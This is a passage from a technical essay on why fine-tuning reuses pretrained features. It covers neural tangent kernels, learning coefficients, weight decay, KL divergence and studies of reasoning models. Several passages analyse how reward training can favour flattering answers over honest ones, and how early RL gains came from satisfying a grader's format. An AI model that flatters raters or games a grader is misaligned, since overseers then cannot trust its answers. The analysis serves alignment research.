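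A detector that does not exist yet has a strength near zero, so the head has almost no signal to use. The layers below could build the detector, but they receive little gradient to do so until the head starts using it. Speed therefore favours pointing to an existing concept over building a new one, more directly than any other measure does. Among existing concepts, it favours those with strong signals, but this ranking holds only at the start. As the weight on length grows, the remaining loss concentrates in the pairs that length gets wrong, and the gradient shifts towards whatever explains those pairs.

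When the whole network is training, the corresponding tool is the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs *x* and *x*′ it is

k(*x*, *x*′) = ∇f(*x*) · ∇f(*x*′)

where ∇f(*x*) lists how the output for *x* would change with each weight. A large value means that training on one input also moves the output for the other. Breaking the kernel into its independent patterns, or eigenvectors, gives each pattern a number μ, its eigenvalue. The network fits a pattern at a rate proportional to μ, and the weight change it needs is proportional to 1/√μ. So in this approximation the fastest solutions are also the nearest ones.

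The approximation treats the network as a linear function of its weights near the starting point. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) derives bounds on the approximation's error when training includes a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. Where the approximation was good, the kernel's eigenvalues correlated strongly with how well LoRA fine-tuning performed, so the gradients at the start of training were informative about the outcome. But the approximation doesn't always hold during ordinary fine-tuning, and a penalty strong enough to make it hold can be too strong for the model to perform well.

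### Volume of good weights

Solutions also differ in how many settings of the weights produce them. If a solution occupies a large region, a learner has more ways to land on it. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, measures this by how quickly the region shrinks as the standard gets stricter. The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to

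ε^λ

where λ is the learning coefficient. In a model where every weight has its own separate effect, λ is half the number of weights. It is smaller when many different settings compute the same function, as happens in neural networks. A low λ means that a solution tolerates a good deal of variation in the weights.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) sets out the central formula, for the free energy of a solution after *n* training samples:

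F ≈ *n*L + λ ln *n*

L is the average loss per sample. A Bayesian learner, which keeps a probability for every possible setting of the weights and updates them all on the data, gives more probability to solutions with lower free energy. It can therefore favor a solution that fits slightly worse but occupies more volume. Suppose one solution's λ is 50 lower than another's, but its loss is 0.001 higher per sample. After 100,000 samples, the lower λ reduces its free energy by 50 × ln(100,000), or about 576, while the higher loss raises it by 100, so the learner favors this solution. After a million samples, the reduction is 691 and the increase is 1,000, so the learner favors the other one. The switch happens at about 670,000 samples.

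Pointing to a pretrained concept probably has a lower λ than building a new detector, because a detector needs many weights at particular values and a pointer needs few. This is an inference from the formula, and it assumes that the learner's initial probability is concentrated near the pretrained weights. Without that assumption, the theory predicts no advantage from having already learned the concept in pretraining.

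Honesty has no such advantage over length. In the earlier example, a head's weights on honesty and length only had to add up to 2 to fit the training pairs. Suppose noise in the ratings makes that total the best fit. The heads with that total form a line, λ is ½ everywhere on it, and the region around the honest end is no wider than the region around the length end. As pairs in which honesty and length conflict accumulate, *n*L grows in proportion to the data while λ ln *n* grows much more slowly, so a large dataset would outweigh any small advantage in volume.

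This is a Bayesian result and may not describe gradient descent, which follows one path through the weights and might never reach the largest region. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but its link to gradient descent remains a conjecture. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls this "a central open question". The formula also leaves out smaller terms. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which uses the formula to compare programs that solve the same problem, says that some of these terms may matter.

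### Output per unit of weight

Developers often train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The quantity to minimise becomes

loss + α × ½‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖, the weight norm, is the distance of the weights from zero and α sets the strength of the penalty. Under this penalty, a mechanism inside the network is cheap if it produces large outputs from small weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call this efficiency and use it to explain grokking. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, then much later switches to a general rule and gets the new ones right.

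Varma and colleagues propose that a network learns to memorise quickly but needs large weights to do it, whereas it learns the general rule slowly but can apply it with smaller weights. Once the network has learned both, training can get the same output from smaller weights by shifting from memorisation to the rule. They tested this on small transformers that learned addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. As the training set grew, memorising needed a larger weight norm to produce the same output, but the general rule did not.

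Below some dataset size, memorising should then be more efficient than learning the rule. To test this, the researchers took networks that had already learned the rule and continued training them on a small subset of the same data. Below a critical size, accuracy on new examples fell from 100 percent to nearly zero, whatever the strength of the weight decay. The networks already had a mechanism that fitted every example, and training replaced it with a new one.

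That result counts against any general claim that existing structure is the most efficient. The claim has some support, because reusing a pretrained concept that the network still needs for other purposes adds only the weight of the connection, and a stronger concept needs a smaller connection. But weight decay pulls weights towards zero, not towards their pretrained values, so during long fine-tuning on few examples, memorising those examples could become more efficient than maintaining a general concept. Varma and colleagues trained their networks to convergence on a simple task, and they note that grokking sometimes occurs without weight decay, so efficiency cannot fully explain it. They also expect realistic networks to contain many mechanisms with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies, instead of two distinct groups.

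### Change in behaviour

The last measure ignores the weights and compares what the model does before and after training. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a prompt *x*, with π₀ the original policy and π the trained one, it is

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(*y*|*x*) × log [π₀(*y*|*x*) ÷ π(*y*|*x*)]

where the sum runs over every possible answer *y*. It is zero if the two policies give every answer the same probability.

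Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning tends to find the high-reward policy closest to the original in this sense. The model learns from answers it has written itself, so training can only strengthen what it already does sometimes. They prove a version of this for rewards that are either 0 or 1. Under certain conditions on the available policies, the standard form of reinforcement learning converges to

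the policy that minimises KL(π‖π₀) among those that always earn the reward

The order of π and π₀ is reversed here, which changes the numbers. If the model can represent any policy, this policy is the original with the unrewarded answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up.

The theorem implies that the fully rewarded policy nearest to the original model can be mostly flattering, even when honesty earns the same reward. Suppose a model gives an honest answer 10 percent of the time, a flattering one 40 percent and a useless one 50 percent, and the rater rewards the first two equally. The nearest fully rewarded policy is honest 20 percent of the time and flattering 80 percent, with a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, from the original. The divergence would be 0.92 for a policy that always flatters and 2.30 for one that is always honest. By this measure, relying on a concept requires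 little change if the model already acts on it often, however well the model represents the alternatives.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested KL divergence mainly as a predictor of forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training. They trained small networks on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned them to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much they forgot about clothing. Across training methods, KL(π₀‖π) on the new task accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34 to 58 percent for measures of weight change. Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original model's outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the divergence mattered more than the method. In language models with 3 billion parameters, KL accounted for 71 percent of the variation.

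Later results are weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgot less than supervised training, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compared ways of training one model to imitate another. It found that the learning rate was the strongest predictor of forgetting, and that whether the model learned from its own answers made little difference. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting that depends on the divergence on the old tasks. A small divergence on the new task does not guarantee a small one on the old tasks.

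Forgetting is also only indirect evidence about which concept training has reused. Policies that give identical answers to every training prompt have the same KL divergence from the original model, even if one relies on honesty, another on what the rater will approve and a third on a newly built detector. A bias towards low KL divergence can favour one of these policies only if they behave differently during training.

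### Where the measures disagree

Some of the conflicts below come from experiments and others from the worked examples.

| Case | Cheaper by one measure | Cheaper by another |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks learning modular addition from plenty of data (Varma and colleagues) | Speed: memorising | Output per unit of weight: the general rule |
| The same networks, with the rule already learned, training on a small subset | Description length given the existing network: keeping the rule | Output per unit of weight: memorising |
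| Two compressed versions of one update (David and colleagues) | Distance from the original update: the version that keeps 3% of the improvement | Behaviour preserved: the version that keeps 86% |
| Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning (Shenfeld and colleagues) | KL divergence: the solution training finds, which stays close to the original policy | Rank: a rank-1 solution, though training makes full-rank changes |
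| Length has three times the strength of honesty, but honesty predicts more labels | Speed: length | Description length, with many pairs: honesty |
| A model flatters four times as often as it is honest, and raters reward both | KL divergence: flattery | Number of weights or rank: no difference |
| One solution has a λ lower by 50 and a loss higher by 0.001 per sample | Volume, below about 670,000 samples: the solution with the lower λ | Loss alone: the other solution |

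## Why would gradient descent reuse a feature instead of building one?

As we saw from the gradient for a reward head, training has almost no signal when a feature does not exist yet, so reusing an existing feature is faster. We can measure this speed advantage in a network with two weights and compare it with the advantage in distance.

### Two weights

Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights:

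output = *v* × *w*

Here *w* is the strength of a feature and *v* is the readout weight, which connects the feature to the output. The training data push the output upward at a constant rate until it reaches a target of 1. The slope of the output with respect to *v* is *w*, and the slope with respect to *w* is *v*. With very small steps, this gives

rate of change of *v* = *w*

rate of change of *w* = *v*

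If pretraining has supplied the feature, the weights start at *w* = 1 and *v* = 0, and at first only *v* moves. The solution is *v* = sinh *t* = (eᵗ − e⁻ᵗ)/2 and *w* = cosh *t* = (eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ)/2, where *t* is the learning rate times the number of steps. The output is then ½ sinh 2*t*, which reaches 1 at *t* = 0.72. By then *v* has risen to 0.79 and *w* to 1.27, so training has connected the feature and strengthened it. The weights have moved a distance of √(0.79² + 0.27²) = 0.83.

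If the feature doesn't exist, suppose both weights start at 0.01. Each then grows as 0.01 × eᵗ, so the output reaches 1 at *t* = ln 100, or about 4.6. By then each weight has moved 0.99, which is a straight-line distance of 1.40 in weight space. Building the feature therefore takes about six times as long as reusing one, but the weights move only 1.7 times as far.

| Start | Time to reach the target | Distance moved |
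|---|---|---|
| Feature present, no connection (*w* = 1, *v* = 0) | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Neither present (both 0.01) | 4.6 | 1.40 |
| Neither present, weaker start (both 0.0001) | 9.2 | 1.41 |
| Feature nearly absent, strong connection (*w* = 0.01, *v* = 1) | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Starting from 0.0001 instead of 0.01 doubles the time but hardly changes the distance the weights travel. The advantage of reuse has no upper limit when measured by speed, but never exceeds 1.7 when measured by distance. With a real loss, the gradient shrinks as the output nears its target. That would change the times, but the weights would follow the same path, so the distances would stay the same.

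The last row of the table shows that a nearly absent feature can grow as quickly as an existing one connects if a strong readout weight is already in place. Reuse therefore has an advantage only if the network lacks strong readout weights for features it hasn't learned yet.

### A penalty for every feature

A diagonal linear network puts many of these pairs side by side. Each input feature has its own hidden weight and readout weight. The network multiplies each feature by both of its weights and adds up the results. (Strictly, each feature has two pairs, one that adds to the output and one that subtracts from it.) Because no two features share a weight, the network is simple enough to analyse exactly.

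In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) pretrain such a network on a task where, typically, one feature in ten matters. They then keep the hidden weights, reset every readout weight to a fixed size γ, and fine-tune on a second task until the network fits it perfectly. This resembles reward model training, where developers attach a new head to a pretrained network.

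When the second task has fewer examples than features, many settings of the weights fit it. Anguita and colleagues derive which of these gradient descent reaches, in the limit of very small steps. It is the one with the lowest total penalty, where a feature whose final weight is β contributes

penalty = (*K*/4) × [1 − √(1 + *z*²) + *z* × arcsinh(*z*)], with *z* = 2β/*K*

*K* measures how much of the feature the network brings to fine-tuning:

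*K* = 2*c*(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β₀/*c*)²)) + γ²

β₀ is the weight that the feature had after pretraining, and *c* is the overall size of the weights before pretraining. λ describes how the layers shared that initial size, from −1 if it was all in the readout to 1 if it was all in the hidden weights. The penalty appears nowhere in the training code. It is a description of where gradient descent ends up.

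The baseline settings in the paper are *c* = 0.001, λ = 0 and γ = 0. With these, a weight of 1 costs 0.23 on a feature that also had a weight of 1 in pretraining, and 2.95 on a feature that pretraining did not use. By this measure, building is about thirteen times as expensive as reusing. For a new feature, the penalty is close to

½|β| × (ln(4|β|/*K*) − 1)

so it rises with the logarithm of how weak the feature was at the start, as the time did in the two-weight example.

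### When pretraining stops mattering

The penalty simplifies at extreme settings. If the initial weights are very small and mostly in the hidden layer (*c* near 0 and λ near 1), the total is roughly proportional to

Σ β² / |β₀|

or the sum of (new weight)² ÷ |pretrained weight|. Suppose pretraining gave one feature a weight of 4 and another a weight of 0.25. Giving a new weight of 1 to the strong feature costs 0.25, and giving it to the weak feature costs 4. Strong old features are cheap, whatever they represent.

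The penalty also doesn't depend on what the network learned in pretraining if the weights before pretraining are very large, or if developers reset the readout weights to a very large size. In both limits, the penalty becomes Σ β², which treats all features alike. With γ = 10 and the other settings unchanged, the penalty for a weight of 1 is 0.0049 on the old feature and 0.0050 on the new one. This happens because, as in the last row of the table, every feature already has a strong connection, so a missing feature can grow as fast as an existing one.

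Pretraining also stops mattering when λ approaches −1 and γ is near zero, because the penalty is then proportional to Σ |β|, which is again the same for old and new features. This results partly from how the model is reset before fine-tuning. Anguita and colleagues add together the hidden weights of the adding and subtracting pairs so that the output starts at zero. When the readout dominated at the start of pretraining, these weights have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so little of the learned feature survives.

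Even in this simple network, whether gradient descent favors reusing a feature depends on the initial size of the weights in each layer. Reuse would be easy in a reward model with a small new head on top of strong pretrained features.

### Reuse against sparsity

The shape of the penalty also affects how many features the network uses. Suppose two features are equally strong and fit the data equally well. An absolute-value penalty is 2 whether the network puts a weight of 2 on one feature or a weight of 1 on each. A squared penalty is 4 for the single weight and 2 for the pair, so the network spreads its weight over both features. Of the two penalties, only the absolute-value one favours sparse solutions, meaning those that rely on few features, when the data allow a choice.

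In *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, Lippl and Lindsey (2023) introduced two numbers to describe how the penalty depends on the new and pretrained weights. The ℓ-order is the percentage by which the penalty rises when the new weight rises by 1 percent. It is 1 for an absolute-value penalty and 2 for a squared one. The feature dependence is the percentage by which the penalty changes when the pretrained weight rises by 1 percent. It is −1 when the penalty is inversely proportional to the pretrained weight and 0 when the pretrained weight has no effect. Lippl and Lindsey proved that the two numbers add up to 1 in their networks. Anguita and colleagues allow a wider range of starting weights and find that the sum lies between 1 and 2. A network that fully favoured both reuse and sparsity would need a sum of 0, which is impossible.

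In intermediate cases, both sparsity and pretraining matter. At the baseline settings, an old feature that keeps its weight of 1 has an ℓ-order of 1.89 and a feature dependence of −0.89. If the new task needs ten times that weight, the values are 1.43 and −0.43, so sparsity matters more and pretraining matters less.

This trade-off is a problem for the optimistic argument, because the conditions that make old features easiest to reuse also encourage the network to use several of them at once. The reward head described earlier could fit its training pairs with honesty, length or a mixture of the two, and under these conditions it would end up with a mixture. Strong reuse therefore doesn't imply that training relies on a single concept.

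A network with a preference for reuse can still build features it lacks. Lippl and Lindsey simulated tasks with 1,000 possible features, of which 40 mattered in pretraining and 40 in fine-tuning, with 20 or 30 in common. Fine-tuned networks needed fewer examples than networks trained from scratch, which indicates that they reused features. They also did better than networks in which only the readout could change, because those networks couldn't learn the missing features.

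Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer can also adjust an old feature to fit a new task. Lippl and Lindsey found that pretraining helped even when the new task's features only resembled the old ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.9 (1 would mean the same direction). The benefit disappeared when the new features were also much weaker than the old ones. A reward model might similarly start with the pretrained concept of honesty and gradually shift it towards honesty in a tone that raters like. Their formula for these networks assumes that training finds the solution nearest to the pretrained weights, which gradient descent does only approximately.

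### Tests on image networks

Anguita and colleagues tested their predictions on ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, then fine-tuned it to tell the other two apart. According to the theory, starting pretraining with smaller weights in the early layers should let the network keep its old features and still select among them. These networks did classify new images more accurately after fine-tuning, although the ranking of the settings was not always consistent. Larger weights throughout the network reduced accuracy. Smaller weights in the final layer after pretraining improved accuracy with a moderate number of fine-tuning examples.

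They also compared the networks' activations before and after fine-tuning. With the settings the theory recommends, the final layer used fewer dimensions after fine-tuning, and nearly all of those had been in use before, as expected if fine-tuning selects from old features. The benefit of small early weights persisted when the researchers fine-tuned on photographs of house numbers, changed the training algorithm, or split the categories 60 to 40.

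These results support the theory's account of which settings help, but they are indirect evidence about reuse. The researchers did not control how many features each task needed or how much the tasks overlapped, and counting shared dimensions does not reveal which concepts they represent.

### Starting from a model that already behaves

A policy differs from a reward model in that it keeps its output layer. When training on a reward begins, it already writes answers, and some of its features already influence them. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, analyse this case. Their diagonal network starts fine-tuning with its pretrained output intact, and they study the limit in which the two layers are almost exactly balanced. The main part of the penalty is then

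Σ |β| over new features + Σ (|β| − sign(β₀) × β) over inherited features

An inherited feature is one that already affects the output. Reusing it adds no penalty if its influence keeps the same sign, no matter how small its old weight was or how large its new one is. Reversing its sign adds a penalty of 2|β|, twice that of adding a new feature of the same size. Feature strength, which was decisive after a reset, now appears only in a smaller correction. If the same holds for a policy, it would be harder to train the policy to use a concept correctly when that concept already affects its actions in the wrong direction than when it doesn't affect them at all.

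Cheap reuse also saves data. With noiseless labels, the number of examples needed to find the correct solution is at most a constant times

*s* + *f* + *m* ln *d*

plus a small term for the desired level of confidence. Here *d* is the number of possible features, *s* the number that matter, *f* the number of inherited features that do not matter, and *m* the number of relevant features that are missing or have the wrong sign. With a million possible features, 20 relevant ones and no irrelevant ones inherited, the formula gives about 48 if pretraining supplied all but two of the relevant features and about 296 if it supplied none.

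With noisy labels, fine-tuning can start to fit the noise by adding features irrelevant to the task. Declèves and colleagues show this in a simulation with 300 features, 40 of them relevant. The error on new data was lowest early in training. By the end of training, the network was using 297 of the features and the error had grown more than 2,000-fold.

Stopping early can prevent this. Declèves and colleagues prove that, given enough data and strong enough signals, training adds all the missing relevant features before any new irrelevant one. They also base a stopping rule on the slope of the loss for the next feature to be added. But irrelevant features that the network inherited may remain, and more data generally won't remove them.

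The guarantee therefore covers newly built spurious detectors but not rival concepts that already influence the policy. If a pretrained model tends to write long or flattering answers, the penalty does not push training to remove those tendencies. They should be even harder to remove than the irrelevant features in the theoretical model, because length and flattery predict ratings, while those features are unrelated to the correct answer. The proofs also assume that features vary independently, which is unlikely for honesty and length.

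### Building a feature without damaging the old ones

Fine-tuning can also distort the features it is supposed to reuse. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a network that has learned all but one of the features it needs. It proves that if the readout weights train much faster than the hidden ones, the network learns the missing feature and leaves the others essentially unchanged. The number of examples required grows with the size of the input but not with the number of features already learned.

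The proof relies on the exception in the two-weight table. The hidden weights for the missing feature start out tiny, so the fast-moving readout compensates by giving that feature a very large weight. This makes the gradient on the feature's hidden weights large, so the new feature changes much faster than the old ones. In this setting, building a feature is fast because the old features alone cannot fit the data.

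In a simulation with 20 old features, Boursier and Flammarion compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning, which uses the same learning rate for all layers. Both brought the training loss close to zero, but ordinary fine-tuning degraded the pretrained features and made larger errors on new data. Training the readout alone first delayed this damage but did not prevent it. A reward model that fits its training comparisons well could therefore have a less accurate concept of honesty than the pretrained network it came from.

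### Depth, attention and rewards earned by sampling

All the proofs above concern networks with one hidden layer. Adding a third weight to the first example, so that the output is the product of three weights, shows why depth could matter. The output reaches 1 at *t* = 99 if all three weights start at 0.01, but at *t* = 0.60 if two are already at 1 and only the last connection is missing. Reuse is now 165 times faster, though the path the weights take is still only 2.3 times shorter. Large language models are unlikely to show such a large gap, because they have connections that carry signals past each layer, few of their weights start near zero, and they contain many partly relevant features that training could adapt.

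Diagonal networks also lack attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a language model draws on. Their features are fixed inputs, whereas attention changes what information reaches a feature from one prompt to the next. Results from image networks suggest that architecture matters. Lippl and Lindsey found that shrinking all the weights after pretraining improved fine-tuning in ResNet-18 but made it worse in a Vision Transformer, which uses attention. The transformer seemed to select among its old features without any adjustment, and their theory could not explain the difference.

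Under the linear approximation behind the neural tangent kernel, features stay fixed, so training would be a very pure form of reuse. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues describe earlier proofs that this approximation can hold for attention-based language models under certain conditions, including that the task is presented through a meaningful prompt.

Rewards earned by sampling are a further gap. The networks above learn from examples with known answers, not from their own attempts as a policy does. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive how a trait such as flattery spreads in a policy. Let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability. For any trait that can be scored from the text of an answer,

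change in the trait's average level = covariance of ω with the trait's score

Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the change equals the share of answers that have it, multiplied by the average of ω − 1 among those answers. If 40 percent of answers flatter the user and a training step makes them 1.5 times as likely, flattery rises by 20 percentage points. If 1 percent admit ignorance and the step doubles their probability, admissions rise by only one point. The equation also implies, as noted earlier, that training cannot strengthen a trait that appears in no answer.

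Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small Qwen model that answered arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on correctness. Their estimates closely matched the measured changes in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model's answers. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a related rule for training on checkable rewards, in which an output's probability changes in proportion to its current value.

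This is the same kind of growth as in the two-weight example, except that the frequency of a behaviour grows instead of the strength of a feature. Feature strength should therefore be a better guide to what a reward model learns than to what a policy learns, because a reward model trains on answers that people have already compared, while a policy learns from its own attempts.

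## Do language models reuse pretrained structure when fine-tuned?

The theory of small networks predicts that fine-tuning will reuse strong features where it can. Researchers test this in large language models by comparing a model's internals before and after fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024) found that Llama-7B and fine-tuned versions of it used largely the same circuit to track which object was in which box, and that fine-tuning had made the circuit work better. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain et al., 2023) found that fine-tuning often put a thin "wrapper" over a small model's abilities, so an ability that seemed lost could return after pruning a few neurons or briefly retraining the model.

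Both patterns have turned up again in larger models, first in research on reasoning and then in research on character.

### Reasoning skills

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and they often backtrack, writing "Wait" and trying another approach. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this behavior in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on solutions written by a stronger model. They ran the base model and the reasoning model over the same 300 reasoning traces. For each model, they computed a direction by subtracting the overall average activation from the average activation shortly before backtracking.

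The two directions were similar (cosine similarity of about 0.74). Adding either one to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack more, and the base model's direction worked about as well as the reasoning model's own. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. So the base model already had the representation, and fine-tuning changed what the later layers did with it, which is close to a direct observation of pointing.

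However, the direction is only part of the explanation. It was active throughout the text and did not reliably predict when the model would backtrack. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals. They studied only one model.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test by trying to reconstruct reasoning models from their base models. They first sorted the sentences in a model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they trained a vector that pushed the base model towards the reasoning model's next token. Then, as the base model solved problems, they added a vector wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, using the reasoning model's activations to choose the category.

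For four models trained only by reinforcement learning, this hybrid recovered about 76 percent of the accuracy gained in training, averaged over three sets of math problems. It steered only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens. For five models that had learned wholly or partly from example solutions, it recovered about 11 percent.

| Qwen2.5-32B, trained by reinforcement learning | Base model | Hybrid | Trained model |
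|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |

Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same size made the hybrid perform worse than the base model. Choosing categories at random cut the recovery from about 77 percent to between 20 and 28 percent in the two models tested. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while training on another model's solutions also teaches new steps.

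The hybrid still relies on the trained model to determine when to intervene and which category to use. The experiment is therefore evidence that the individual steps are reused, but the part that controls when each one occurs could be new. Venhoff and colleagues note that the low recovery for models trained on examples may be partly due to a failure to find good vectors.

Both studies include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Ward and colleagues found a reused direction in it, yet the hybrid recovered only about 1 percent of the model's gain on one benchmark and did worse than the base model on the other two. A model can evidently reuse a pretrained signal within a mechanism that is otherwise new or heavily altered, so finding one reused direction doesn't show that training reused the whole skill.

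### Training a vector instead of the weights

If reinforcement learning mostly redirects existing abilities, a training method that can do little else should work nearly as well. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* gives some evidence of this. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that training one vector per layer, with every weight fixed, matched full reinforcement learning on standard mathematics benchmarks. Each vector is the same for every token, so it cannot detect anything and can only push the activations in a fixed direction. The existing layers then process the shifted activations.

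*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a vector at a single layer, which made its effect easier to trace. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half the gap between the base model and full training. It mainly made the model start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the base model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the word was "Step", and the effect was smaller.

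Vectors at earlier layers worked differently. One at the second-to-last layer acted mostly through the final layer's feed-forward part and made the Qwen model more likely to write words like "calculations" where it might have written "solution".

Some of these vectors also worked in related models. When Sinii and colleagues trained vectors on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B and added them to its instruction-tuned version, they got 94 percent of the improvement that the second model's own vectors gave. Other pairings did much worse, and one reduced accuracy.

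Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trainable parameters to get close to the results of full training. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training 196 parameters was enough to get 87 percent of the improvement from full training across six mathematics benchmarks. The trend with size makes more sense if larger models already have more of the skill, since there is no obvious reason why building a new mechanism would take fewer parameters in a larger model.

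The structure that reinforcement learning reuses can be superficial. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 13 checkpoints of training on mathematics. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on activations from all the checkpoints so that each feature meant the same thing throughout.

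Most of the change from reinforcement learning was in about ten features, and was largest near the output. Training strengthened features for arithmetic symbols, mathematical markup and breaks between steps, and weakened features for the objects and units in the problem. When Du and colleagues added the strengthened features to the base model, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5 to 19.2 percent, compared with 17.5 percent after reinforcement learning. Accuracy changed much less when they ignored the format, so much of the early gain came from putting answers in a format the grader could read.

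Training for another 2,000 steps improved the reasoning, raising accuracy from 30 to 41 percent when answers were scored regardless of format. Du and colleagues also found a set of features that the model needed for arithmetic reasoning. A fixed change to the model's activations could reproduce the formatting, but adding these features to the base model recovered only a small fraction of the gain in reasoning.

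### Counting the changed weights

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported that reinforcement learning changed only 5 to 30 percent of a model's weights across seven algorithms and ten models, although the changes to nearly every weight matrix had almost full rank. At first sight, this sparsity suggests that training leaves most of the model's structure alone.

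The number of weights that appear to change depends on the format they are stored in. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that the usual 16-bit format loses any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.5 has to move by about 0.002 before its stored value changes. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the sparsity disappeared in a more precise format. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding only amplifies a real bias in which weights reinforcement learning changes. As evidence, it reports that the changed weights overlap less than chance would predict with the principal weights, which matter most to a matrix's dominant directions.

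But Morris and colleagues got most of the benefit of full training by adjusting only those dominant directions. The location of the changes in unrestricted training is therefore weak evidence of where a solution could be, and even weaker evidence of whether a change connects an old feature or creates a new one. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that the weight changes in different reinforcement-learned models are nearly perpendicular, while those from supervised fine-tuning share directions. It also finds that the share of changed weights grows as reinforcement learning continues.

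### Abilities the base model lacked

A common test of whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should catch up with the trained model given enough tries. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) summarises several studies in which this happened. In a small example with another Qwen model, Du and colleagues took 29 problems that the trained model got right but the base model got wrong on its first answer. The base model solved all 29 within 64 tries.

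This fits the Price equation, under which training can strengthen only what the model already writes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a new way of reasoning would help most on problems where every attempt fails, but those problems provide nothing to reinforce.

Yet some trained models do solve problems on which the base model shows no sign of success:

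| Source | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a family of programming puzzles | 0% in 128 tries | 100%, with training in stages |
| *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), mazes with two turns | 0% in up to 512 tries | about 10% |
| *KARL* (2026), tasks for an agent that searches for information | best score in 16 tries | exceeded in 2 tries |

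The number of tries matters a great deal because a model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has an 85 percent chance of failing 16 times in a row, a 28 percent chance of failing 128 times, and less than a 1 percent chance of failing 512 times. The *KARL* result could therefore still come from making rare successes common, though it also held for new problems. The puzzle and maze results are harder to explain that way, because the base models failed on whole families of problems.

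Qu tested the boundary between these cases with two operations on five-digit strings. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit. Qu taught three small models to do each operation almost perfectly, but did not teach them to combine the two. None of the models could solve any of 150 test problems that required sequences of two to four operations, even with 64 tries at each problem. Reinforcement learning then raised Gemma-3-1B to 48 percent but had no effect on the other two models. Qu later found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 practice problems before reinforcement learning, which was enough for it to start improving.

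A few examples made a large difference. After Qu showed 100 worked combinations to Qwen3-1.7B, the model solved 6 percent of the test problems on a single try, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45 percent. With 300 examples, it solved 75 percent before reinforcement learning and 99 percent after.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar pattern in problems that chain several calculations together. After a model had seen examples with two parts, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. This conflicts with earlier work in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills without examples. One possible explanation, based on Qu's Gemma model, is that a few lucky successes may be enough.

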